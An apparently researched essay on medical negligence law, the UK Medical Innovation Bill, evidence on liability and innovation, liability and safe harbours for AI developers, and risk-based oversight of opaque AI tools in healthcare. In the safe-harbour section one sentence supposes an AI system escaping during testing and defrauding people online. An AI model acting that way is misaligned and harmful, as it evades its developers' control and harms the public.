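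A doctor with no supporters will probably lose a negligence claim. Hoppe and Miola concede that such a doctor may be a misunderstood genius, but think the law has to accept that risk because the doctor will more often be dangerously wrong. They also argue that a doctor who stays with a failing treatment risks a claim. That seems overstated, since a doctor who follows accepted practice can nearly always find a responsible body of colleagues who do the same.

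### American law and The T.J. Hooper

Many American states similarly allow a doctor to follow a school of thought that a respectable minority of the profession accepts. Some courts instead require a "considerable number" of supporters. Both versions give more protection to a treatment that already has a following than to a completely new one.

American courts traditionally let doctors set their own standard of care through custom, but did not let most other trades do so. The leading case on other trades is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a gale sank coal barges that two tugs were towing up the Atlantic coast. With working radios, the tugs would have received storm warnings in time to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, although a suitable one cost little compared with the cargo. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable despite this custom. He reasoned that common practice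 is usually prudent, but a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new and available device, so the courts must in the end decide what care requires.

Medicine has slowly moved in the same direction. In *Helling v Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often influence judges, approved a restatement on medical malpractice. It defines reasonable care by what similar practitioners regard as competent, and treats custom as evidence that a jury may reject. State courts are free to ignore the restatement. Where they adopt it, doctors will find it easier to justify leaving an outdated practice, and following custom will protect them less from liability.

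English judges can reach similar results through the Bolitho qualification. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999) on a failure to use available diagnostic technology. The risk of serious harm was small, but the court found it illogical not to refer the patient. In *Bradfield-Kay v Cope* (2020), nobody disputed that other surgeons performed the operation as the defendant had, but the judge did not accept this as a Bolam defence.

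### Who is the responsible body for AI?

Suppose a developer releases a novel AI system after two weeks of safety testing, and the system injures someone. Employees of rival developers might truthfully testify that two weeks is normal. On a simple reading of Bolam, their testimony could defeat a negligence claim.

The doctors who disagreed about relaxant drugs in 1957 had no obvious common financial interest in the answer. AI developers do, because each falls behind if it tests for longer than its rivals. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition rewards companies for putting new capabilities ahead of thorough safety work, and that safety is largely checked by the companies themselves or by evaluators they hire. The Bolitho qualification requires that the risks have been weighed, and a practice that spreads under such pressure is weak evidence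 that anyone has done so. A court would learn more from experts with no stake in the release, such as academic researchers, independent testers or safety engineers from other industries, and *De Freitas* shows that they need not be numerous.

*The T.J. Hooper* gives a claimant another way to prove negligence. Kierans and colleagues use it to argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can already carry legal weight. If a reasonable developer would follow the framework, the fact that most developers do not is no defence. Courts would still have to agree that the framework describes reasonable care.

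Hand's comparison of costs is harder to make for AI than for tugs. In a 1947 case he expressed it as a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*. The danger of gales to barges was well known, but nobody can give a reliable *P* for a system whose behaviour its developer cannot predict. The formula can still give a threshold. If an extra test costs £100,000 and would prevent a loss of £50 million, omitting it is negligent whenever the chance of that loss exceeds 1 in 500. A developer who cannot say whether the chance exceeds that figure has a poor case for skipping the test.

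### Opaque systems and the standard of care

The person using an AI system may have a better excuse than its developer. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) argued that negligence law may no longer provide a remedy for people injured by AI tools that advise a human. These tools are valuable because they find patterns that their users cannot see, so users often cannot tell the tools' errors from their successes. Under any theory of negligence, people are not at fault for harm that greater care could not have prevented. Courts normally adapt the law as they become familiar with a technology, but Selbst thought that corporate secrecy and the speed of AI development might prevent this. He concluded that legislation would at least have to require interpretable and transparent systems.

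Whether a departure is negligent depends largely on how specific the foreseeable harm must be. Every user knows that a diagnostic tool will misread some scans, but hardly any can predict which ones. If the general danger is enough, as it seems to have been in *Hepworth*, a hospital that installs the tool without any means of catching mistakes can be negligent. If the claimant must show that someone could have foreseen the particular error, Selbst is right and most claims will fail. Berz reads the 1954 phenol decision as protecting defendants from risks beyond the knowledge of the time, even when the injury is of a familiar kind. AI tools are already known to make mistakes, although some of the ways they fail may be beyond present knowledge.

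Berz is more hopeful than Selbst that existing law can cope, largely because much of the responsibility would fall on those who design, approve and endorse a tool. A hospital should have enough information to validate a tool before adopting it, and each output should come with enough explanation for a doctor to assess it. A doctor can have a duty to use or rely on the tool only when both conditions hold.

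Michael Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz quotes, predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require using a machine for some kinds of diagnosis once it was demonstrably better than human doctors. Berz objects that a better average can hide systematic harm to a minority. Suppose doctors read 90 per cent of scans correctly in every group of patients. A tool could read 95 per cent correctly overall but only 59 per cent correctly for a tenth of patients, if it read 99 per cent correctly for the rest. A doctor treating someone from that tenth would have good reason to disregard the tool.

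This objection supports testing a tool separately on different groups, which can be done without explaining how the tool works. Requiring an explanation with every output is more controversial, since doctors used aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. But a doctor who receives a strange recommendation has to decide whether to follow it for this patient, and overall accuracy figures help little with that.

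Opacity also makes carelessness difficult to prove. Berz argues that a court may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control, so a developer or hospital should not benefit from keeping poor records. This would help a claimant when somebody deleted the logs or never tested the system properly, but much less when the developer has handed over everything and still cannot explain the output.

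## Whether innovators need protection from negligence claims: the UK Medical Innovation Bill and the evidence

Under the Bolam test, a doctor who tries something new may have a good defence, but finds out only after a patient has been harmed and has sued. Lord Saatchi, a Conservative peer and advertising executive whose wife had died of cancer, believed that fear of such claims stopped doctors from innovating. He introduced the first version of his Medical Innovation Bill in the House of Lords on 3 December 2012 (UK Parliament, *Medical Innovation Bill*, 2012). The Bill offered doctors a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability if they followed a stated procedure.

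### The procedure and the protection

The bill's wording changed several times. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the June 2014 version would have required a doctor to consult colleagues and notify a "responsible officer", a senior doctor who oversees other doctors. Saatchi dropped the notification in October, when he adopted amendments prepared by Sir Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the National Health Service (NHS). Saatchi's reason was that the officer might have no expertise in the patient's condition. After these amendments, the main provisions were as follows.

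| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1(2) | A doctor who departs from the accepted treatments for a condition is not negligent if the decision is taken responsibly |
| 1(3)(a) | The doctor must obtain the views of at least one appropriately qualified doctor |
| 1(3)(b) | The doctor must take full account of those views, as any responsible doctor would |
| 1(3)(c) | The doctor must obtain any consent that the law requires |
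| 1(3)(d) | The doctor must consider the patient's opinions and requests, and the risks and benefits of the new treatment, the accepted treatments and no treatment |
| 1(3)(e) | The doctor must take any other steps needed to make the decision accountable and transparent |
| 1(4) | An adviser is qualified if he or she has expertise and experience with patients who have the condition |
| 1(5) | Nothing in the clause permits treatment for the purposes of research |
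| 2 | Doctors who do not use the procedure can still rely on the Bolam test |

The Bill protected a doctor's decision to use a treatment but not the way the doctor carried it out, so a surgeon who had followed every step the Bill required would still be liable for a careless incision. It applied only in England and Wales, and no doctor had to use it.

The Bill covered every condition, although its supporters talked mostly about cancer. Lord Turnberg proposed limiting it to terminal cancer and any other conditions the government specified. According to the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Innovation Bill* (2014), Saatchi sympathised but declined because he thought all doctors and patients were entitled to certainty. The Bill therefore applied to far more than desperate cases like *Simms*.

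### The case for deciding in advance

Saatchi said he aimed to "bring forward the Bolam test to the point of treatment". His colleague Dominic Nutt explained the argument to lawyers in *Saatchi Bill will stifle explosion of NHS litigation*. A doctor who is sued has to find a responsible body of medical opinion in support after the event and hope that a court accepts it. Under the Bill, the doctor would consult colleagues first and treat the patient with more confidence. Nutt wrote that senior doctors in centres of excellence might already feel free to innovate, but that others had told Saatchi's team they did not.

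Early consultation could also protect patients. A specialist who sees a flaw in the plan before treatment can prevent an injury, while an expert witness can only help the patient win compensation afterwards.

Nutt had a personal reason to want treatment outside trials. He had had surgery for a neuroendocrine tumour, a rare cancer, and only one British trial was open to patients with the disease. It compared two existing treatments, neither of which would save lives, and it excluded him because he had insulin-dependent diabetes. Researchers might never run a trial that could provide the evidence patients like him needed.

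Saatchi also believed that a doctor who gave the standard treatment, knowing that it would fail, was safe from a negligence claim. Miola (2019), in *Postscript to the Medical Innovation Bill*, calls this mistaken. But in practice Saatchi was nearly right, because the Bolam test protects accepted practice so well. If doctors can face claims for harmful innovation but hardly ever for harmful standard treatment, a cautious doctor has a reason to give the standard treatment even when a new one would be better for the patient. This is the best argument for the Bill, and it holds even if every doctor understands the law.

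### Why most medical and legal bodies opposed it

Critics replied that the law already protected responsible innovators. The Medical Defence Union's *Medical Innovation Bill more likely to inhibit than promote innovation* (2015) argued that doctors innovate all the time and that there was no evidence that a new law was needed. The union defends doctors against negligence claims and would gain from fewer claims, so its opposition carries some weight.

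The Bill's structure supports this criticism. Because clause 2 preserved the Bolam defence, any doctor who could win a case under the existing law would still win it. The Bill could change the result only for doctors who had followed its procedure but either had no responsible body of opinion supporting them or relied on an opinion that failed the Bolitho requirement of logic.

Hoppe and Miola saw two ways a court might treat such a doctor. If it used something like the Bolam test to decide whether the decision was "responsible", the doctor would lose and the Bill would have added nothing. If it asked only whether the doctor had sincerely followed the steps, the doctor would win, and a patient injured by a treatment that no responsible doctor would support would receive no compensation. They thought the second reading more likely, because nobody can settle the legality of a treatment in advance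 if a judge is free to re-examine it later.

Earl Howe, the health minister speaking for the government, rejected the second interpretation, telling the Lords that the October amendments required the doctor to act responsibly "in an objective sense". Nutt likewise wrote that the Bill would not protect doctors who ignored clear opposition or surrounded themselves with "yes men". These assurances made the Bill safer for patients but removed much of the certainty it was meant to provide, since a court would still have to decide whether the doctor had ignored good advice or chosen compliant advisers. Howe accepted that claims might rise slightly while the courts tested the new law, as an opponent of the later Bill reminded the Commons (Hansard (2015)).

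The adviser's role was the weakest safeguard. Sarah Wollaston, a doctor who chaired the Commons Health Committee, pointed out in December 2014 that the adviser did not have to see the patient, read the notes or be independent (Parallel Parliament (2014)), so two doctors at the same private clinic could satisfy the requirement. She read out a letter from the head of a company that promoted a protein called GcMAF as a cancer treatment. He promised terminal cancer patients who had not had chemotherapy an 80 per cent chance of being free of cancer within a year. He employed seven doctors and hoped Saatchi's Bill would change the law in Britain. Wollaston thought any of the seven could easily find a colleague at the clinic to approve the treatment.

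Nutt explained that the Bill required a colleague's views rather than agreement because senior doctors had told Saatchi's team that they would hesitate to approve a treatment formally without the patient's complete history, but would be happy to offer their thoughts. This is sensible for an informal discussion but a poor basis for immunity, because a specialist who does not know enough to approve a treatment does not know enough to check it either. The Royal College of Surgeons of England wanted doctors to consult a multidisciplinary team at the very least, and suggested that specialist associations could review difficult proposals. It thought the existing Bolam test would arguably cover the associations' involvement, so doctors could have had better advice without a new law.

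Critics also doubted that anyone would learn from the new treatments. Wollaston called the proposal the "medical anecdote Bill", because treating patients individually, without a comparison group, would not show what worked. Under pressure from Lord Hunt, Saatchi accepted an amendment requiring doctors to follow any professional rules on registering their results. But the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, had no intention of setting up a register, as Miola notes, so there would have been no rules to follow.

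Howe had resisted a firmer duty to record results. He feared that a doctor who failed to record them might lose the Bill's protection, which would make the Bill more demanding than the Bolam test. The barrister Lord Pannick answered that such a doctor could still use the Bolam defence (Parallel Parliament (2015)). Pannick was surely right, and a doctor who asks for extra legal protection can reasonably be expected to tell others what happened to the patient.

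The Bill could have reduced the supply of good evidence by drawing patients away from randomised trials. A trial participant may receive the standard treatment or a placebo, whereas a patient treated under the Bill would certainly receive the new drug. Miola points out that the harm would be greatest in rare diseases, where losing a few participants can make a trial impossible. Supporters could answer that many of these patients had no trial to join, as Nutt's own case showed. The Bill had no clause limiting its protection to patients who had no trial to join, which would have met much of the objection.

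### How the Bill became an Act about a database

The Lords passed the Bill in January 2015. Pannick, who supported the final amendments, doubted that fear of litigation deterred responsible innovation, but thought the amended Bill would do no harm. In the Commons, an objection from a single MP would have forced a debate, and there was no time for one before the general election in May. Wollaston and the Liberal Democrat MP Julian Huppert had both said they would object, so the Bill's team did not put it forward.

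In June 2015 the Conservative MP Chris Heaton-Harris introduced a successor, the Access to Medical Treatments (Innovation) Bill, which Miola says kept the negligence provisions almost word for word. It met the same opposition. The patient-safety charity Action against Medical Accidents warned in its *Briefing Access to Medical Treatments Innovation Bill* (2015) that the bill would help rogue surgeons and leave patients without a remedy for treatment that the existing law would call negligent. An opponent in the Commons committee said that "innovative" treatment meant anything outside the accepted range, and that negligent treatment falls outside that range too (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 1*).

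Heaton-Harris and his allies removed all the negligence provisions in January 2016, according to the Medical Research Council's *MRC position statement on the Access to Medical Treatments (Innovation) Act*. What remained became law on 23 March 2016. Section 2 of the *Access to Medical Treatments (Innovation) Act 2016* allows, but does not require, the health secretary to make regulations for a database of innovative treatments in England and their results. Another Act already gave the same power. The minister George Freeman estimated that setting up a database would cost £5 million to £15 million.

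No government has brought the database provisions into force. On 10 August 2026, more than ten years after the Act became law, the official legislation website still marked sections 1 to 3 as "prospective". Only section 4 is in force, and it covers the Act's title, where the Act applies and how the other sections come into force. The Medical Research Council had supported a database as a way to record treatments given under the negligence provisions, but said the database's purpose was no longer clear once those provisions were removed.

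### British evidence that doctors fear claims

Both sides in Parliament argued about whether doctors were afraid to innovate, but neither had measured it. According to Hoppe and Miola, the Department of Health's consultation paper gave no evidence that the law was stifling innovation. The Medical Defence Union replied to the consultation that it had "no experience or evidence" that its members were unsure when they could innovate. In November 2014, a hundred leading cancer specialists said in a letter to *The Times* that negligence law did not hinder their work.

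This evidence counts against a widespread problem but cannot rule out a smaller one. Nutt expected leading specialists to feel confident already, and a doctor who gives the standard treatment may never ring a defence union to ask about the alternative. But Nutt's own evidence came from conversations with doctors whom he did not count or describe.

The number of negligence claims is little help in deciding whether innovators need protection. The NHS Litigation Authority received 10,129 claims in 2012/13, almost 11 per cent more than in the year before, and thought about 40 per cent of them had no merit. The total does not show how many claims concerned new treatments, and it cannot include treatments that doctors decided not to try. NHS hospitals normally pay the damages for their doctors' mistakes, so a hospital doctor is likely to fear the stress of a claim and the harm to their reputation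 more than the financial cost.

### American evidence on liability and new products

Economists have mostly studied how liability affects companies. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using the cost of liability insurance to measure their risk of being sued. Firms with higher liability costs did more research and development when those costs were low to moderate, but the effect reversed at very high levels. For the average firm, liability raised research spending relative to the firm's size by 15 per cent, presumably because safer products lead to fewer claims. However, the comparison covers only a few years, and some firms may pay higher premiums because they develop novel products.

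Doctors come into the picture in Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, which appeared in a law and economics journal the following year. The two economists studied American states that capped damages for pain and suffering, which makes malpractice claims less costly for doctors. Their model can be put in simple terms. Suppose a device brings the patient a benefit *b* and carries a risk *r* of a bad outcome, and a bad outcome costs the doctor *c* on average in claims, lost time and reputation. The doctor values the device at *b* − *cr*, and so prefers a new device to an old one when

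*b*(new) − *b*(old) > *c* × [*r*(new) − *r*(old)].

A cap that lowers *c* makes avoiding a claim worth less to the doctor. The doctor therefore becomes more willing to use the new device if it is riskier than the old one, and less willing if it is safer. Theory alone cannot show which effect is larger.

Galasso and Luo counted patents for medical devices in each state from 1985 to 2005, when 25 states introduced or removed caps. They compared each state with itself before and after the change, allowing for national trends. Inventors filed about 14 per cent fewer device patents when a cap was in place, or roughly four fewer a year in a typical state. The fall was concentrated in fields with frequent negligence claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and caps had no clear effect on dental and optical devices. Caps also did not affect patents for non-medical measuring instruments, which suggests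 that the states with caps were not simply becoming less inventive.

On average, the threat of claims encouraged new devices. But patents record inventions, not doctors' decisions to try something on a patient. Caps also had no significant effect on the most valuable fifth of patents, so the inventions lost under them may not have included many breakthroughs.

A cap lowers *c* for every treatment, but the Bill would have lowered it only for departures from accepted treatment. In the same model, that always makes the new treatment more attractive to the doctor, whether or not it is safer. With complete immunity for the new treatment, a doctor might choose it even if it were slightly worse for the patient, because only the old one would carry a risk of a claim. This distortion would probably be small in England, where claims over accepted treatment seldom succeed, but the model gives no reason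 to expect selective immunity to lead doctors to choose better treatments.

Liability can still seriously damage innovation. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that it did so in the market for medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants, because it could still pay. Makers of silicone breast implants faced a similar wave of lawsuits, and large suppliers began to withdraw their materials from makers of all kinds of implants.

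Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants. In a 2019 draft, they estimated that implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices after 1990. American firms also did worse than foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. The cause was therefore probably the loss of materials rather than a general loss of confidence in implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

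Implants accounted for a small part of DuPont's sales, so the company had little to gain from them and a great deal to lose. It also had no control over their design. Exempting such a supplier from liability removes little incentive to take care, since patients could still sue the manufacturer. A doctor who proposes an untested treatment is in a different position, because the doctor decides whether the patient receives it.

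*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a later study, examined how lawsuits affected the companies sued. It followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to launch a new product in the category concerned. The decline did not spread to other categories and ended soon after the case did. Devices launched during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones, so patients may have been better off without some of the products that were never launched.

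Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber examined doctors' everyday decisions more directly in a 2019 study of the American military health system. Service members cannot sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their families can, and everyone can sue over care in civilian hospitals. Using these differences and the closure of hospitals on military bases, Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5 per cent, without measurable harm to patients. Doctors evidently respond to the threat of claims. But the study measured how much care they gave, not how new it was, so it supports Nutt's complaint about defensive medicine better than his claim that immunity would produce new treatments.

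None of these studies measured how often doctors try untested treatments, and all come from the United States, where juries often set damages. They don't support the general claim that less liability means more innovation, but they do justify protecting a party that bears a large share of the liability, earns little from the product and cannot make it safer.

### Safe harbours for AI developers

AI developers face the same timing problem as Saatchi's doctors, since a court may decide what reasonable care required only after a system has caused harm. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a safe harbour for companies that build the most advanced systems. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards. A developer could voluntarily join one of these bodies, which would certify the developer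 and audit it every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort (the branch of law that includes negligence) over harm that users cause by misusing its models.

The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as when a system escapes during testing and defrauds people online. A private body could withdraw a developer's certificate. The commission could withdraw the private body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose protection.

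Ball's scheme answers two of the objections to the Bill. A certificate exists before any harm occurs and anyone can check it, whereas under the Bill only a court could have confirmed that a doctor had decided "responsibly". The judgement is also made by a licensed organisation that has to show its independence from industry, rather than by a colleague chosen by the innovator.

Certifiers could still become less independent, because developers would choose among them and might favour the most lenient. Ball expects the shared loss of protection to discourage this, since no careful developer would want to depend on a lax certifier. But the commission might be reluctant to withdraw a licence, because doing so would punish careful developers along with careless ones. Ball himself calls withdrawal a blunt instrument for serious misconduct.

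Compensation is a harder problem, because a certified developer that was careless, but not grossly so, would owe nothing to the victims of misuse. Critics of the Bill made the same complaint on behalf of patients, but patients would at least have consented to the treatment. Someone who loses their savings to AI-assisted fraud has not consented to anything, and the fraudster may be impossible to find.

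Ball justifies the protection by comparing AI with electricity and the telephone network, whose providers are not liable when customers use these services to commit crimes. He also notes that American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to get liability insurance in the 1980s. That history is consistent with Viscusi and Moore's finding that very high liability reduces innovation, but it does not show that AI developers face liability that high.

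The implant suppliers are a better test of the argument. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI start-ups could suffer as implant makers did if large suppliers refused to serve them. Like DuPont with its polymer, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every product that others will build with it. But DuPont earned little from implants and could not make them safer, whereas an AI developer makes its money from the model and can make misuse harder, for example by monitoring requests and training the model to resist manipulation. Ball lists both among the safeguards he wants. The case for exempting a company that only supplies chips or data-centre space is stronger.

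American legislators took up the idea in 2025. California's SB 813, as introduced, would have given developers certified by private bodies a defence in injury lawsuits. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems for clients, if the developers publish technical descriptions of their models and document known failures. Such documents would help a doctor decide when to trust a tool. But the Act would not require an outside body to judge whether the tool was safe enough. In this respect it would demand even less than Saatchi's Bill, which required the opinion of at least one other expert.

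Ball mentions a weaker form of protection that avoids much of the difficulty. Certification could create a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. This would help careful developers in court, but claimants could still rebut the presumption with evidence that the certifier had missed something important. Ball expects that some developers would then decline to join. Their refusal would be informative, because a developer confident in its safety work loses little by letting a court examine it.

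## Deciding whether it is treatment or research

Lord Saatchi's Bill gave no protection to treatment "for the purposes of research", and the judge in *Simms* said that giving pentosan could not be a research project. Both relied on the distinction between treatment and research, which determines who examines an untested intervention before a patient receives it. An ethics committee must normally review a surgeon's plan first if it counts as research, but the surgeon often needs only the patient's consent if the plan, which may involve exactly the same operation, counts as innovative treatment. Innovative treatment is a departure from accepted treatment made mainly to help the particular patient.

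### The American, British and international tests

In 1974 Congress created a national commission on research ethics, which issued the Belmont Report in 1979. The report defined practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client" that have a reasonable expectation of success. It defined research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to generalisable knowledge, which applies beyond the people taking part. A doctor who departs from accepted practice is not doing research merely because the procedure is new. But the commission wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied early, and it expected medical practice committees to insist on this.

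Under these definitions, a doctor who tries something solely to help a patient, without a reasonable expectation that it will work, is engaged in neither practice nor research. Pentosan was arguably such a case, since none of the doctors in *Simms* expected it to succeed.

The Common Rule, a set of regulations shared by many US federal agencies, similarly defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Marshall University's guidance quotes this definition alongside one from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which defines research as any experiment that involves a test article (a product it regulates, such as a drug or device) and one or more human subjects. Under the FDA's definition, the experimenter need not be seeking general knowledge, so trying an unapproved device on one person can count. A new surgical technique that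 uses ordinary instruments does not meet it, because no test article is involved.

In Britain, the Health Research Authority (HRA) oversees research ethics committees. Its *UK Policy Framework for Health and Social Care Research* (2017) defines research as an attempt to derive generalisable or transferable new knowledge with scientifically sound methods. The definition covers attempts because researchers may not learn until the end whether their findings apply elsewhere, and it includes badly designed studies.

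*Understanding the difference between research and non-research activities*, the Health Research Authority's guidance for health organisations adopting AI, advises them to examine their intentions and warns that these can change. It also states that only researchers may allocate treatment at random. According to the authority's table *DefiningResearchTable Oct2022* (2022), however, a hospital that introduces a new intervention solely to improve its own service is doing "service improvement", which does not need ethics committee review.

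The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, an ethical code first adopted in 1964, addresses unproven interventions but is not itself law. WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) shows the latest changes beside the 2013 wording. A doctor may try an unproven intervention on an individual patient when approved options are inadequate and the patient cannot join a trial. The 2013 version did not include the condition about trials. The doctor must take expert advice, weigh the risks and obtain consent, and the intervention should afterwards be studied in research. Doctors must never use this route to get around the protections for research participants.

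### One surgeon under four tests

Suppose a surgeon devises a new technique using ordinary instruments, tries it on one patient, then on ten, and publishes the results.

| What the surgeon does | Belmont and the Common Rule | HRA | Helsinki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on one patient whom standard surgery cannot help | Practice, given a reasonable expectation of success | Not research | Allowed with expert advice and consent, if the patient cannot join a trial |
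| Operates on ten patients, choosing the technique for each one's benefit | Still practice, though the Belmont commission wanted early formal research | Not research | The technique should become the subject of research |
| Operates on ten patients under a plan to find out whether the technique works | Research | Research | Research |
| Looks back through the ten patients' records and publishes | The analysis may be research, but the earlier operations do not become so | The same | Doctors should share the data where appropriate |

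In the second and third rows, ten patients have the same operation and face the same surgical risks. The rows differ only in what the surgeon set out to do, but most surgeons want both to help their patients and to learn whether the technique works. A surgeon who starts out treating individuals may, by the fourth operation, be selecting patients and measuring results with a paper in mind. If the committee first hears of the technique when the surgeon wants to analyse the records, it is too late to protect the patients' health, and the committee can protect only their privacy.

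The tests also create a bad incentive. A surgeon who writes a protocol and decides beforehand what to measure has to wait for a committee's approval, while one who operates without a plan does not. Patients are probably safer with the first surgeon, whose work certainly produces more knowledge that can help later patients.

### Should oversight depend on intention or risk?

Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, describe Belmont's approach as a "segregation model", in which no activity can be both research and practice. The usual justification, given in an older NHS leaflet, the Research Ethics Service's *Defining research*, is that research may involve more risk, burden or intrusion than ordinary care and may give the researcher a conflict of interest. For example, a doctor who needs 200 participants has a reason unrelated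 to a patient's health to recruit that patient.

Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues challenged this model in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2013. They argued that the distinction is a poor guide to risk, so patients get too much protection in some studies and too little in ordinary care. Suppose researchers randomly assign patients to one of two long-established blood pressure drugs. The study needs full review, even though each patient gets a drug their doctor might have prescribed anyway. A surgeon inventing an operation may not need any review. Faden and Kass wanted oversight to depend on the risks and burdens an activity adds, whether it is called treatment or research. They also thought health systems have a duty to learn from routine care.

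Defenders of the distinction can reply that patients care about more than risk. Many people expect their doctor to choose a drug for them personally, and would want to know if a computer had chosen it at random. That is a good reason to tell them and ask for their consent, but a weaker reason to require a long committee review before comparing two familiar drugs.

Conflicts of interest support the segregation model less clearly than its defenders suppose. A surgeon who hopes to become known for a new operation has a reason to recommend it too, even if no one is enrolled in a study. The risk of a new procedure is hard to estimate, but the surgeon's intention is no easier to check, because only the surgeon knows it. For untested treatments, at least, Faden and Kass have the stronger case.

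### The gap in English law

McHale (2019), in *Falling Between the Gaps Post the Declaration of Helsinki*, argues that English law neglects innovative treatment, the risky side of this divide. Regulation of researchers has grown since the 1990s, but the law deals with innovative treatment mainly through negligence claims and occasional prosecutions, which come after the harm. In 2001 the Bristol Royal Infirmary inquiry recommended that ethics committees approve new and untried invasive procedures, but no general law requires this. Fertility treatment is an exception, because a statutory authority has licensed both treatment and embryo research under a 1990 Act.

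Some hospitals review innovations voluntarily. The Royal Brompton and Harefield trust in London has a group that considers proposals for new procedures, made up of senior doctors, nurses and managers and a member from the patient liaison service. Applicants must explain the rationale, the expected benefit, the training needed and how they will obtain consent. They must also report bad outcomes.

McHale would make such review a legal requirement. She suggests calling these procedures "experimental" and giving the HRA statutory powers to approve them. Scrutiny would be proportionate to risk, and breaking the consent rules would carry criminal penalties. She points out that drug regulation since thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, has not stopped the development of new medicines.

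Her plan would have protected patients better than Saatchi's single adviser, but it has two practical difficulties. One is that some patients cannot wait. Combined safety and ethical review of a drug trial takes 41 days on average, according to the Health Research Authority's *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* (2026), and a patient with sporadic CJD may have only months to live. The plan would need an emergency route for such patients.

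Deciding what to review is also difficult, because surgeons adjust their techniques all the time. The Access to Medical Treatments (Innovation) Act 2016 defines innovative treatment as a departure from the existing range of treatments for a condition. McHale notes that this could include an old treatment that doctors have abandoned. The Act also lists off-label drug use (use outside the terms of a drug's licence), which is often standard care.

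### The UK clinical trials rules of 2026

New regulations for drug trials took effect across the UK on 28 April 2026, and they match research oversight somewhat more closely to risk. The government's guidance *Clinical trials for medicines* describes "notifiable" trials. A trial may qualify if it uses a licensed drug in the normal way, follows the dosing of an earlier approved trial, or already has approval from certain foreign regulators. The medicines regulator authorises these trials automatically within 14 days unless it finds a reason for full review. An ethics committee still reviews the trial as usual, and the joint decision comes within 30 days.

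Low-intervention trials can also use simpler consent procedures. In return for faster approval, all researchers running drug trials must now by law register them and publish a summary of the results.

These changes address half of Faden and Kass's complaint, because they reduce the regulation of low-risk research without adding any for high-risk treatment. They also do not apply to trials of surgical techniques or medical devices. The Health Research Authority sets out similar expectations for those trials in its *Guidance on changes to non-CTIMP clinical trials and other research*. It acknowledges that these expectations are not legally enforceable, so the position of the surgeon with the new technique has not changed.

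### Sorting opaque AI tools by risk

*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) proposes a risk-based scheme for hospitals that want to use AI tools nobody can fully explain. It argues that these tools, like statins and paracetamol, are justified by reliable performance rather than by an explanation of how they work.

The hospital first checks whether there is a reasonable scientific case for the tool. Evidence from other fields, such as finance or engineering, can count, and the hospital does not need proof that the tool works in patients. It then looks for reasons the tool could fail in practice, such as patients who differ from those in the training data, incompatible equipment or unclear legal responsibility. It also checks what approval regulators require.

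Next, the hospital estimates the tool's risks and expected benefits. For each possible harm or benefit, it multiplies three numbers:

score = probability × magnitude × uncertainty, where uncertainty = 1 ÷ confidence.

Confidence runs from 0 to 1. Allen and colleagues would base the magnitudes on what a reasonable person would think and adjust them after consulting patients. The formula divides by confidence, so weak evidence raises the score. This is suitably cautious for harms, but for benefits it makes the tool look better when the evidence is poor. A benefit with a probability of 0.5 and a magnitude of 10 scores 5 at full confidence but 10 at a confidence of 0.5. Multiplying benefits by confidence would correct this and give 2.5. The scheme sets no numerical thresholds and leaves the final weighing to discussion among clinicians, which limits the effect of the error, but a hospital should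 not use the formula for benefits as it stands.

If the risks outweigh the benefits, the hospital rejects the tool until better evidence appears. If the balance is unclear, it consults a wide range of experts and may proceed if they reasonably disagree with one another, but not if they agree that the tool is a bad idea. The level of risk determines how the hospital may introduce the tool.

| | Standard use | Innovative use | Experimental use |
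|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from current practice | No added risk | Moderate | Significant |
| Ethics committee approval | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Human oversight | Minimal, with regular monitoring | People check the tool's outputs | People check the tool's outputs |
| Evidence to collect | Monitoring after introduction | Comparison with the existing method, for example in a randomised trial | Early studies of safety and usefulness, after testing away from patients |
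| Examples | Writing discharge summaries, analysing diagnostic images | Ranking emergency patients by urgency, allocating donor livers | Choosing embryos for IVF |

Finally, the hospital considers whether the tool is worth its cost. Patients who will deal with the tool directly must be able to refuse it.

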